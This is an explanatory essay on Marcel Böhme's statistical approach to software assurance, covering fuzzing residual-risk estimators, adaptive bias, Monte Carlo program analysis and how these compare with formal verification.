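# Marcel Böhme's case for statistical guarantees in software assurance

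## What a test campaign that finds no bugs leaves unknown

Marcel Böhme leads the Software Security research group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany. The group develops tools that automatically search programs for security flaws, and Google and Microsoft run some of them continuously on hundreds of projects. Since 2018, Böhme has also argued that a search that finds no flaws should still produce a numerical estimate of the remaining risk, with a stated accuracy.

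Most of this testing is fuzzing. A fuzzer generates a very large number of inputs and runs the program on each of them. To fuzz an image viewer, it might take a valid picture file, change a few bytes, open the changed file in the viewer, and repeat thousands of times a second. One run of the fuzzer is called a campaign and may last minutes or months. A greybox fuzzer uses feedback from the program, typically by keeping the inputs that reached new code and building later inputs from them, while a blackbox fuzzer uses no feedback.

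An oracle is whatever testers use to decide whether the program behaved correctly on each input. In fuzzing it is usually a crash detector. Testers can also compare the program's output with that of a second program that does the same job, given the same input. Every oracle misses some kinds of bugs. For example, a crash detector won't catch an image viewer displaying a picture in the wrong colours.

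Suppose the viewer has opened ten million damaged files without crashing. Residual risk is the probability that the next file reveals a bug, which differs from the probability that the viewer contains one. A viewer that crashes on exactly one possible file contains a bug, but its residual risk is close to zero because the fuzzer will almost never produce that file.

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a model of a program satisfies a stated specification for all inputs. Rushby (1993), in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, gives the example of proving that a program computes whole-number square roots correctly. For every integer x with 0 ≤ x < 2^16, the program must return an integer y with y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². For x = 10 the right answer is 3, since 9 ≤ 10 < 16. A tester could try all 65,536 values. With 64-bit inputs, trying every value would take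 more than half a million years at a million tests a second, but a proof by induction can cover any number of cases in a finite argument.

### A certificate without a threshold

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, begins his case with a meeting he attended the year before, hosted by a large company that assesses security for governments and industries. The company's main product was a blackbox fuzzer for network protocols, which had a role in certifying medical devices under an industrial security standard, IEC 62443-4-2. The fuzzer was meant to find flaws that an attacker could exploit over the network. Such flaws can kill patients, and researchers had already described attacks on an implantable defibrillator that let the attacker control when it shocked the patient's heart.

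Böhme wanted to know how the company decided that a device had been tested enough. The certification scheme specified neither an amount of fuzzing nor an allowable level of residual risk. Even if it had set a risk level, the assessor would have had no statistical method for checking a running campaign against it. The individual security researcher decided when to stop, and the company said this decision was based mostly on experience.

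Fuzzing was only one part of the certification, which also covered the manufacturer's development process and the device's security functions. The story is also about a single unnamed company, and Böhme himself labels it a vivid anecdote, under a quotation from the psychologist Steven Pinker about how such anecdotes mislead people who should be looking at statistics. Still, by his account, two devices could receive the same certificate after very different amounts of fuzzing.

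Böhme proposes that testers should be able to estimate four quantities during a campaign. Here, n is the number of inputs run so far, and m is the number of further inputs the tester has the resources to run.

- Residual risk: after n inputs and no bug, the probability that the next input reveals one.
- Cost and benefit of continuing: how far that probability would fall after m more inputs.
- Testability: how hard the program is for any fuzzer, measured by how much an average input reveals about the program's behaviour.
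- Effectiveness: how many different behaviours this fuzzer would eventually expose if it ran without limit.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018), the longer paper that sets out his statistical framework, gives the example of a researcher who fuzzes a program for a week and exercises 60% of its branches, the alternative directions that execution can take at a decision point. Without statistical estimates, she cannot tell how long it would take to reach 70%, or whether 70% is even possible. There may be branches that no input can reach, so she may have finished days ago. With the estimates, a client could ask for a residual risk of at most one in a hundred million, and she could work out how much more fuzzing that would take. A certification body could publish similar thresholds.

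### The case against extrapolating from tests

All this assumes that tests provide information about untried inputs, which computer scientists have long doubted. *On Estimating Incorrectness in the Absence of Evidence* (Böhme, 2026) starts with the best-known statement of that doubt, from Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 Turing lecture, that testing can show the presence of bugs but "is hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Dijkstra's point is logically sound, because passing tests cannot prove that a program has no bugs unless they cover every possible input. Böhme does not dispute this. He points out that people trust a program more after a month of clean testing than after a minute, and asks whether that difference in confidence can be quantified. The question matters because most long campaigns end without finding a bug.

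In *STADS*, Böhme reads Dick Hamlet and Ross Taylor as arguing that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can report with any degree of confidence that none exists. Their claim in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990) is milder. They attacked a common practice in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes, try one or a few from each class, and release the software if everything passes. They compared this with random tests drawn from the operational distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different executions occur in real use. They wrote that this kind of random testing is the only standard for reliability in use.

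If a program fails with probability p on each use, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. To be 99% confident that p is below one in a million, a tester needs (1 − 0.000001)^N to fall to 0.01, which takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. One passing test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

Hamlet and Taylor do allow confidence from clean tests, provided there are enough of them and they resemble real use. They are pessimistic about the stronger claim that a program has no defects. They estimated that supporting it would take further orders of magnitude more tests, too many ever to be practical, though they also called the theory behind that estimate more questionable. Böhme's view seems to conflict with theirs because he describes residual risk in two ways. *Assurance in Software Testing* describes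 it as the probability that the next input exposes a vulnerability, and elsewhere as the risk that an undiscovered vulnerability still exists. His methods estimate only the first, so they do not answer the objection to declaring a program free of defects.

John Rushby gives a reason why testing should tell us less about software than about other engineered things. Engineers can calculate how air will flow over a wing and check the calculation with a modest number of wind-tunnel tests. Böhme makes the same point with a bridge, which responds continuously to load, so tests at a few critical points support a prediction about the whole structure. A program, however, moves through discrete states, and changing one input bit can send it down an entirely different path. Rushby concludes that without continuity there is "little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones".

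Yet later in the same report Rushby accepts that software failures have a rate. A design fault causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, but those circumstances arise at random, so it makes sense to speak of a probability of failure per hour. His practical objection is to the amount of testing required. American guidance for airliners puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at around one in a billion per flight hour, and demonstrating that by test would take about a billion hours without failure, a little over 114,000 years. Parallel machines and faster hardware would reduce that time by a factor of ten or a hundred. Better statistical methods would not answer his objection if they still needed a comparable number of tests.

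### Böhme's reply

Böhme answers the argument from discontinuity by denying that extrapolation requires similar inputs to behave similarly. A pollster who questions a thousand randomly chosen voters can estimate a party's share of the vote without assuming that neighbours vote alike. Böhme likewise treats each generated input as a random draw and estimates the probability that the fuzzer's next input will show something new. The tester does not need to know in advance how many behaviours the program has or how probable each one is. The estimators come from ecology, where biologists use them to work out how many species a survey has missed.

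This mathematical result holds for any program, provided the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Blackbox fuzzers meet this condition, but greybox fuzzers don't, because each discovery changes what they try next. In 2018, Böhme listed the resulting bias as a problem that still needed correcting.

People trained in formal methods tend to reply with a counterexample. Take a program that crashes only when its 64-bit input equals one particular number. A billion clean random tests of this program look just like a billion clean tests of a correct one. Böhme's answer is empirical and rests on the assumption that typical programs are not built like that. *STADS* states the underlying hypothesis that the rare behaviours a campaign has already found carry information about the ones it has not. His first experiments supported this hypothesis, but no theorem does, and anyone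 can write a program that violates it. Some ordinary programs come close to doing so unintentionally. Many file formats begin with a fixed "magic number", and a program that does not find the right one rejects the file before any of the interesting code runs.

How much the bet matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. For the trick program, the probability that the next random input causes a crash is about one in 18 quintillion, so a tester who reports a negligible residual risk is correct. But any estimate of how many behaviours remain undiscovered will miss the crash. An attacker who reads the code, sees the comparison, and types in the number is a more serious problem.

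Böhme points out that a detector for memory errors will not recognise an input that gives an attacker administrator rights, even if the fuzzer generates one. Similarly, an Android fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never trigger a bug that depends on low battery. He therefore states the assurance as the probability that an attacker with no more resources than the assessor, and no better a fuzzer, discovers a vulnerability that the assessor did not.

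An attacker who uses only the defender's fuzzer has become less typical. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google regularly uses on V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, and BigSleep is a bug-finding system built on a large language model. In six months Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep 45, with an overlap of 25%. This comparison tends to understate overlap, so Groß also ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which put the overlap at roughly 60%. Even with 60% overlap, a language model could find bugs after a Fuzzilli campaign had found none. A low residual risk estimate would then be accurate for Fuzzilli but would not reliably predict what an attacker with other tools might find. In 2018 Böhme rightly asked for sound ways to combine estimates from fuzzers that search different parts of the input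 space, but a language model reading source code is very different from the random sampler that his mathematics describes.

### Statistical testing before 2018

The idea of estimating reliability from failure-free tests is much older than Böhme's work. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, explained the practice to suppliers of the European Space Agency. They define statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces the test cases with the same probabilities as in actual use. An oracle judges each run, and a long enough period without failure supports a quantitative claim about reliability. Under reasonable assumptions, however, software that has run for a time t without failure has only an even chance of running for another t without failure.

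Engineers had by then applied the method to serious projects, including the software of the primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. At AT&T, John Musa reported a tenfold fall in the problems customers reported with a telephone system, although the company had introduced other quality measures at the same time. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the method's weak point is the operational distribution. An error in it that hardly affects a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand can invalidate a claim of one in a million. The distribution is especially hard to guess for software that people use directly, because they find uses the designers never imagined.

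The guidelines also cite a 1992 paper by Miller and colleagues, *Estimating the Probability of Failure When Testing Reveals No Failures*. Böhme's biography on the website of FSE, a software engineering conference, therefore exaggerates when it credits him with "the first statistical framework" for statements about correctness after a test campaign that finds no errors.

Böhme did add a use for the other information that tests produce. The simple calculation from failure-free runs records only passes and failures, so ten million passes count the same whether the program repeated one behaviour or did something different each time. Böhme also records the coverage elements that each input exercises, which are countable pieces of behaviour such as statements, branches or paths. A campaign that still reaches new paths every hour has plainly not finished, even if nothing has crashed, and the tester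 can extrapolate from the rate at which new paths appear. Without this record, the tester could not estimate how much behaviour remains unexplored or how much more another week of testing would reveal.

He also takes his inputs from the fuzzer instead of from a model of ordinary use. The tester therefore doesn't have to construct an operational distribution, which Musa estimated takes between a person-week and a person-year. This approach also suits security, because an attacker is not an ordinary user. But the residual risk he estimates is a probability over the fuzzer's inputs, so it doesn't provide what Littlewood and Strigini wanted, which was a failure rate in use, such as that of a defibrillator in a patient's chest.

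## Estimating remaining risk from rare program behaviours, 2018–2026

An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest for a month will not catch every species that lives there, but can use the catch to estimate the chance that the next insect will belong to a new species. That chance is probably low if nearly every insect caught belongs to a species that turned up many times, and higher if a large share of the insects are the only one of their species in the catch.

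STADS, the framework Böhme published in 2018, treats fuzzing as a survey of species. Each generated input is like a trapped insect, and its species is the behaviour testers choose to record, such as the input's path through the code. Böhme hypothesises that the rare species carry almost all the information about the undiscovered ones, because any campaign would find the common ones.

### From singletons to a probability

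The main formula, the Good–Turing estimator, dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing and I. J. Good were breaking Enigma codes. It divides f1, the number of behaviours seen exactly once, by n, the number of inputs.

This works because any one of the n inputs could have come last. The last input is a discovery only if no other input showed the same behaviour, which makes that behaviour a singleton. This is true of f1 of the n inputs, so f1/n is a natural guess for the probability that the next input is a discovery.

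If a behaviour has probability p on each input, the chance that it first appears on the input after the nth is p(1 − p)^n. Summing this over all behaviours gives the expected discovery probability. The chance that the behaviour appears exactly once in n inputs is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and summing that gives the expected number of singletons. Dividing this number by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected discovery probability one input earlier. With millions of inputs, the difference between the two expected discovery probabilities is trivial.

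To relate new behaviour to bugs, Böhme splits each species in two, according to whether the oracle reports an error. If the campaign has found no error, every species with an error is still undiscovered, so the probability that the next input reveals a bug cannot exceed the probability that it reveals a new species.

### A week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo

Böhme ran American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a greybox fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours AFL had run 63.6 million inputs without a crash and had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them singletons. The Good–Turing estimate was 447 / 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, AFL had only 95 singletons, and the estimate had dropped to about 0.8 in a million.

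AFL's display would have misled the tester both times. At 12 hours, it showed that almost 18 minutes had passed since the last new path, which looks as if the campaign had nearly stopped finding new paths, but the estimate implied a new one about every minute and a half. At 24 hours, it showed that AFL had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but by then the expected wait for another was about 15 minutes.

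A tester may also want to know how many paths remain. For this Böhme uses the Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, which also needs f2, the number of behaviours seen exactly twice. The expected numbers of behaviours seen zero, one and two times are:

- E[f0] = Σ (1 − p)^n
- E[f1] = n · Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1)
- E[f2] = n(n − 1)/2 · Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−2)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the product of the other two. Rearranging this, and dropping a factor of (n − 1)/n that is practically 1, shows that the expected number of unseen behaviours is at least E[f1]²/(2·E[f2]). Chao1 is this expression with the observed counts in place of the expected ones. It is a lower bound, and is close to the true number only if the very rare behaviours are all about equally rare.

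At 12 hours f2 was 70, so Chao1 gave 447²/140, or about 1,430 unseen paths, for a total of roughly 6,370. By that estimate, AFL had found 78% of the paths. By the end of the week AFL had run 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was 18% above that figure. The 24-hour estimate, about 5,200, was too low, since AFL later found more paths than that. The display at 24 hours showed 98% path coverage, but AFL had found about 94% of the total estimated at the end of the week.

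A lower bound should not overshoot by 18%, and chance explains only part of the excess. The rest probably arises because AFL keeps and mutates the input that first reached a new path, so it soon produces the same path again. Singletons, the paths seen exactly once, then disappear faster than they would if every path kept a fixed probability.

The same problem affects forecasts. To predict how many behaviours the fuzzer will have found after m more inputs, Böhme uses

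S(n + m) = S(n) + f0 · [1 − (1 − f1/(n·f0 + f1))^m],

where S(n) is the number found so far and f0 is the estimated number unseen. With the 12-hour figures, the formula predicts about 370 new paths in the following 12 hours. AFL found about 150.

Forecasts of statement coverage were more accurate, partly because the total number of statements is known. Böhme published eleven, and eight were within one percentage point of the actual figure. In one of the others, AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for minute 15 was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes this jump, the kind of discontinuity that worried Rushby, to AFL's adaptive sampling.

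His wider study covered six programs, from a 44,000-line parser to the 3.5-million-line network analyser Wireshark. He fuzzed each one ten times for 100 hours each, about 8.2 months of machine time in all. He reports that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision, that both improved as the campaigns went on, and that an estimate from one campaign was fairly representative of others of the same length. But he counted paths as the species, so the study tested how well the formulas predict new paths, not how closely new paths track new bugs.

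### How far the formula itself can be wrong

Good–Turing has very little bias when its assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the bias at no more than 1/n, which for the 12-hour campaign is about 1.6 in a hundred million. Lee and Böhme, in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly On Information About the Seen*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, go further and write out the expected unseen probability as a series:

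E[f1]/n − E[f2]/C(n, 2) + E[f3]/C(n, 3) − …

Here f3 is the number of behaviours seen three times, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. Good–Turing is the first term. Lee and Böhme build a less biased estimator by keeping the later terms, except for a final remainder that cannot be calculated from the data. Their result also supports part of the STADS hypothesis, because it expresses the total probability of unseen behaviours almost entirely in terms of counts of seen ones. It does not provide a similar expression for the number of unseen behaviours, since a handful could have the same total probability as millions.

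For a long fuzzing campaign, the extra terms hardly matter. In the libjpeg-turbo example, the second term is 70 divided by about 2 quadrillion, which is 200 million times smaller than the first.

Random error is a bigger concern. The 2017 paper also gives a bound on the estimator's total error that holds for every distribution. At 95% confidence, the bound guarantees only that the 12-hour estimate is within about 0.016 of the true value, a margin more than 2,000 times the estimate. A standard large-sample approximation gives a much smaller error, around a tenth of the estimate, but it still requires every input to come from one fixed distribution, and AFL's inputs do not.

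### Greybox fuzzers and false confidence

A greybox fuzzer changes the distribution of later inputs each time it adds an input to its starting files, called seeds. The probability of hitting a particular bug therefore tends to rise during the campaign. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

Suppose a fuzzer is testing an image viewer, and its first ten million inputs all have a damaged header, so the viewer rejects them immediately. The fuzzer then generates a file with a valid header, keeps it and starts mutating it. Perhaps one input in a hundred now reveals a new behaviour. After a thousand such inputs there are about ten singletons, or behaviours seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimator divides these by all ten million inputs, which gives a discovery probability of about one in a million, 10,000 times too low.

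In 2018 Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries slowed. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, reports a probabilistic analysis that supports this expectation under assumptions Liyanage considers realistic. But the bias may fade too late to help. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that blackbox estimators substantially and systematically underestimate the risk of greybox campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell below the permitted risk might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk that low. For a certifier, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it, because the device passes with more risk than the certificate states.

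The 2021 paper introduced two kinds of corrected estimator. The Reset estimator uses only the singletons recorded since the fuzzer last added a seed, or a chosen number of seeds. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate Good–Turing count for each seed and averages the counts, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that seed.

### Many new blocks from one input

A different problem appears when testers count basic blocks, the short stretches of code that always run from start to finish. An input follows one path but can run thousands of blocks, and if it enters unexplored code, many of them will be new at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, a paper they presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in April 2026, separate three quantities:

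residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The coverage rate is the expected number of new coverage elements on the next input. For whole paths, it equals the discovery probability because one input can add at most one path. For blocks, it can be far larger than the discovery probability, and Good–Turing estimates the coverage rate rather than that probability.

Their example is an imaginary program with two main branches. Most inputs take the right branch and run 20 to 30 blocks. Inputs rarely take the left branch, which runs about a thousand. After 99 inputs, there are 4 singleton blocks and the Good–Turing estimate is 0.04. The 100th input is the first to take the left branch. The number of singletons rises to 1,021 and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability.

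Lee and Böhme count inputs instead of blocks. Their estimator is the number of inputs that contain at least one singleton, divided by n, which in the example is 3/100 = 0.03. The earlier argument about coming last applies because an input with at least one singleton would have shown something new if it had come last, however many singletons it contained. They take the idea from a 1993 paper by Ma and Chao on Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to occur together.

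A naive implementation of the new estimator would record every block that every input ran. A day of fuzzing the network library libpcap would produce more than six trillion entries. Lee and Böhme avoid this by storing the new blocks from each input together as a cluster. When a later input runs one of those blocks, they delete that block from its cluster, and the number of non-empty clusters is the count they need. They also show that the fuzzer can ignore some blocks. For example, if one block always leads to one of several others, tracking those others is enough to determine whether an input contained a singleton. This removed 43% of the blocks on average.

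They tested the estimator on eight programs from FuzzBench, a standard benchmark for fuzzers, with AFL++ modified to run as a blackbox fuzzer. To find the true discovery probability after n inputs, they ran another n and counted how many reached new code. One run on the font library FreeType had produced 425 singletons but only 59 clusters after 24 hours, and 58 of the next n inputs reached new code.

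Across the eight programs the median error was about one-fifth of Good–Turing's. Lee and Böhme also measured how far past the right moment a tester would run the fuzzer by waiting for the estimate to fall below a set threshold. By this measure their method wastes about one-seventh as much time. The gains vary a great deal, as these averages over 20 runs show:

| Program | Threshold | Minutes until truly reached | Stop time with Good–Turing | Stop time with new estimator |
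|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 10⁻³ | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| FreeType | 10⁻⁴ | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| libpng | 10⁻⁷ | 291.7 | 565.1 | 539.3 |
| libpcap | 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

On SQLite, a tester who relied on Good–Turing would have kept fuzzing for almost six hours after the target was reached. This wastes machine time but doesn't lead anyone to certify a program too early. On libpng, the new method hardly helped, probably because each input runs fewer blocks and so reaches fewer new ones at a time. On libpcap, both estimators failed because blackbox fuzzing rarely discovers anything there and the true probability is too small to estimate well.

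Lee and Böhme then compared the estimates with actual bugs, using versions of four programs that contain crashes a blackbox fuzzer can find within a day. Good–Turing's average error was 124 to 3,557 times the true residual risk, and the new estimator's was 39 to 348 times. Program by program, their figures show a 3- to 20-fold improvement, though they describe it as one to two orders of magnitude. Most of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because most new code does not contain a crash. So a client who demands a discovery probability below one in a million is probably getting a much lower risk of bugs than that.

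The results for greybox fuzzing are less reassuring. The Reset estimator, one of the two corrections from 2021, was on average about 2,600 times too low. Part of this error may come from the formula, which, as Lee and Böhme print it, divides the number of recent singletons by the number of all inputs since the campaign began. The Mean Local estimator was on average about 70 times too high. Replacing singletons with clusters reduced that error to about 33 times, but made almost no difference for the compression library zlib, where the estimate stayed about 600 times too high. One reason is that the estimator gives a high default value to seeds the fuzzer has not tried yet, and some campaigns keep adding such seeds.

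Most testers use greybox fuzzers, and they can therefore get a conservative estimate, but not yet an accurate one. Plain Good–Turing is a poor fallback. When it is applied to block counts from a greybox campaign, adaptive bias lowers the estimate and clustered singletons raise it, and these errors don't necessarily cancel.

### The cost of the next discovery

Liyanage also found that the discovery probability follows a power law, so it falls in a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes as the number of inputs grows. He fitted lines to the first 10,000 inputs of campaigns that ran to a billion, and for most programs the lines explained more than 97% of the variation.

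If the probability that the next input finds something new falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n inputs, each doubling of the campaign yields roughly the same number of discoveries. The second million inputs would find as much as the next two million, and those as much as the next four million. Böhme and Brandon Falk reported this pattern in 2020, in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, after fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, and each additional bug might require doubling their number.

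Campaign length affects how low a discovery probability a certifier can require. Under the same 1/n rule, lowering the permitted probability from one in a million to one in a hundred million makes the campaign a hundred times longer. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for longer to find bugs the defender missed faces the same steep increase in fuzzing time.

### What the number covers

Each of these estimates applies only to the program, fuzzer and oracle used to produce it. Böhme compares the fuzzer to a net that cannot hold insects smaller than its mesh. For example, a fuzzer that limits file size will miss bugs that only larger files trigger, and the estimate will exclude those bugs even if such files are common in real use. The inequality between residual risk and discovery probability likewise covers only errors that the oracle would report.

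A low estimate can therefore mean that the fuzzer is stuck. If the fuzzer never produces a valid header, the viewer keeps rejecting its files in the same few ways, the singletons disappear, and the estimate falls towards zero while most of the program remains untested. The estimate is accurate for that fuzzer's next input, but it does not measure the risk to a user who opens a real picture.

Testers can look for this problem by comparing the code that the fuzzer has reached with the code it could reach. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out that static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can put an upper limit on the reachable code. The exact amount is much harder to find, and they note that a precise and efficient way to compute it would also solve software verification.

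## Statistical guarantees and formal verification compared, 2019–2026

A fuzzer's inputs differ from those of a program's users, so an estimate based on fuzzing does not give the failure rate in use. In *MCPA*, Böhme (2019) proposed sampling the users' own runs instead. He called this Monte Carlo program analysis, after the technique of solving an intractable equation by evaluating it at random points. An engineer picks a property that each run either has or lacks, such as the absence of memory errors, adds a lightweight check for it to the program, and counts violations during normal use. The method needs no source code, and its statistics do not depend on the program's size.

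### The bound for zero failures

The bound starts from the expression behind Hamlet and Taylor's 4.6 million clean tests: if each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The engineer chooses δ, the risk she accepts of being wrong, and finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly that chance:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n

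If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below δ. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that the estimate is within a chosen error of the true value with a chosen confidence, here 1 − δ. Medical researchers use the same formula at 95% confidence, where ln(20) is about 3, so if none of n patients had a side effect, its rate is probably below 3/n.

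Böhme's contribution was to point out how many runs large companies already have. Netflix handled 86.4 billion requests a day in 2018. If none of a day's requests exposed a security flaw, the probability that a request exposes one is at most ln(100)/(8.64 · 10¹⁰), or about 5.3 · 10⁻¹¹, with 99% confidence.

Böhme describes this as the probability that an undiscovered flaw exists, as he had with residual risk, but it bounds only the failure rate per request. At 86.4 billion requests a day, a rate of 5.3 · 10⁻¹¹ means an average of 4.6 failures a day, so software within the bound could still have a flaw that users trigger several times on a typical day. To estimate the probability that a flaw exists, the engineer would also need to assume how common such flaws are in similar software.

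Engineers at Facebook had asked how long to wait without a recurrence before calling a crash fixed, and the same approach helps answer this. If 1,000 of the 86.4 billion requests had failed before a patch, about 400 million requests without a failure afterwards would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate had fallen. Netflix would receive that many requests in about seven minutes.

### What the sample has to be like

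The guarantee rests on four assumptions, which Böhme says software testing already shares:

- Every run ends. A server request does, but an operating system may run indefinitely, so the engineer has to divide its activity into separate units.
- The check can observe every failure.
- The runs are independent, and each has the same probability of failing.
- The sampled runs represent the later runs that the guarantee is meant to cover.

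Dependence between runs can greatly weaken the bound. If Netflix's traffic came in batches of 1,000 requests that always succeeded or failed together, a day would contain only 86.4 million independent trials, and the bound would be 1,000 times higher. Böhme suggests statistical tests for independence. For programs in which one run affects the next, he recommends a different method that models transitions between states.

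Sampling real use removes the need to guess the operational distribution, the step that Littlewood and Strigini considered the weak point of statistical testing. But use changes over time, and a new release changes the program itself. Seven minutes of evening traffic after a patch, for example, may not include the overnight job that caused the crash. The formula does not account for these differences, so the bound shrinks as n grows even if the sample no longer resembles later use.

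### Known and unknown losses

In *Statistical Reasoning About Programs* (2022), Böhme compares sampling with formal reasoning. He says formal reasoning covers all inputs and calls it "the only means to guarantee correctness for safety-critical programs". Researchers have used it to verify an entire microkernel, the small core of an operating system.

Böhme's objection concerns large programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. The static analysers that companies run on large codebases therefore make compromises. Many popular ones are neither sound nor complete, which means they can miss bugs of the kind they look for and can also raise false alarms. Infer's developers at Facebook warn that it can raise false alarms and reports only certain types of bug. Users of such tools have no measure of how many bugs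 the tools miss.

Sampling reduces accuracy by an amount the engineer can calculate. If Netflix saved computing time by checking one request in 100,000, it would observe 864,000 requests a day, and the bound would rise to about 5.3 · 10⁻⁶. Google's GWP-ASan similarly guards a small random share of memory allocations in Chrome and on Android phones, with almost no effect on speed. In 18 months it found more than 140 bugs in Chrome and over 2,000 in other Google products.

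Böhme is right about the random error, but an unrepresentative sample adds another error, and its size is unknown, as is the number of bugs Infer misses. He acknowledges that runs of most real systems are neither independent nor identically distributed. He also lists rare events and deliberate attacks as open problems. One of GWP-ASan's developers says the tool is not meant to detect attacks in progress, because it is too unlikely to be guarding the right piece of memory.

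### Sampling against symbolic execution

*Statistical Reachability Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2023) tested both approaches on the task of calculating the probability that a random input reaches a particular assertion in a program. Probabilistic symbolic execution uses the source code to work out the conditions an input must meet to follow each path to the assertion, counts the inputs that meet them, and divides by the number of possible inputs. A newer tool, PReach, calculates a probability for each branch and combines these probabilities. The sampling method runs the program on n random inputs, counts the c runs that reach the assertion, and estimates the probability as (c + 2)/(n + 4), which is above zero even when c is zero.

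Lee and Böhme started with 142 Java programs from a software verification competition and dropped those in which reaching the assertion depended only on a simple comparison, leaving 32 programs that averaged 35 lines. They worked out the true probabilities by hand and gave each tool 15 minutes per program. The table splits their results by whether the assertion is realistically reachable.

| Method | Correct on 20 reachable assertions | Correct on 12 with probability zero or nearly zero | Total |
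|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic symbolic execution | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| PReach | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Sampling | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Symbolic execution failed on 11 programs because the tool did not support their arithmetic or string operations. It timed out on two with loops and got four wrong because it did not account for integer overflow. Sampling took less than a second on every program except one, which took 4,904 seconds. That was well over the time limit, so a strict count would give sampling 31.

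Sampling's 12 successes in the third column are weaker than they look. Its estimate was one in a million each time, because the formula always gives that value when two million runs never reach the assertion. One of these programs fails only when its input is exactly 1,000. Symbolic execution correctly put the probability at about 4.7 · 10⁻¹⁰, and sampling's estimate was some 2,000 times higher. In six others, no input can reach the assertion, and symbolic execution returned exactly zero for all six, which the sampling formula never does. Lee and Böhme did not include ordinary verifiers, which try to prove that an assertion cannot fail but do not calculate a probability.

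But a small code change could make the tools that analyze source code give wrong results. In one program, Lee and Böhme replaced the number 3 with a call to an external script that returns 3. Both tools then reported that a quarter of inputs reached a practically unreachable assertion, while sampling gave the same result as before.

Lee and Böhme also tried sampling on ten C programs of up to about 45,000 lines, with a new estimator that uses the program's structure. To estimate the probability of reaching a statement that no run has reached, it starts from nearby code that the runs did reach and multiplies by an estimated chance for each remaining step. With a tenth of the runs they would expect to need to reach the statement once, the new estimator was typically wrong by a factor of about 8, compared with 19 for the simpler formula and 260 for Good–Turing. They suggest that static analysis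 could improve such estimates by identifying statements that no input can reach.

### Why Böhme rejects guarantees in security

Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, argues that no method can guarantee that a software system has no security flaws. One reason is that defenders don't know every property the system needs. For example, processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early, a technique called speculative execution. Security researchers later realised that this can make the timing of cryptographic code depend on the secret key, so an attacker can recover the key by measuring small timing differences. Nobody would have included this timing in a specification before someone recognised that it mattered.

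His other reason is that every model of a system leaves something out. Zenbleed, a bug in AMD's Zen 2 processors disclosed in 2023, leaked data from basic operations such as copying memory or comparing text, even between virtual machines. A formally verified program running on these processors could still leak secrets, because its proof assumes that the processor works as specified.

Both arguments also count against statistical guarantees. If a run had leaked a key through its timing, a memory-error detector would have recorded the run as a success. Sampling has the advantage of running the real program on the real processor, so the sample includes hardware faults. But Zenbleed leaked data only when particular instructions ran within a precise window of time, and it did not necessarily cause a crash, so an engineer counting crashes could have missed it.

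Attackers pose another problem for sampling. Suppose one Netflix request in 100 billion exposes customer data. The bound of 5.3 · 10⁻¹¹ is correct, but an attacker who discovers that request can send it every time. The attacker's requests do not come from the distribution that Netflix sampled, so the bound does not apply to them. A proof that no request exposes the data also covers the attacker's request, provided the model is accurate. Proof has a clear advantage here, and the essay offers no statistical answer.

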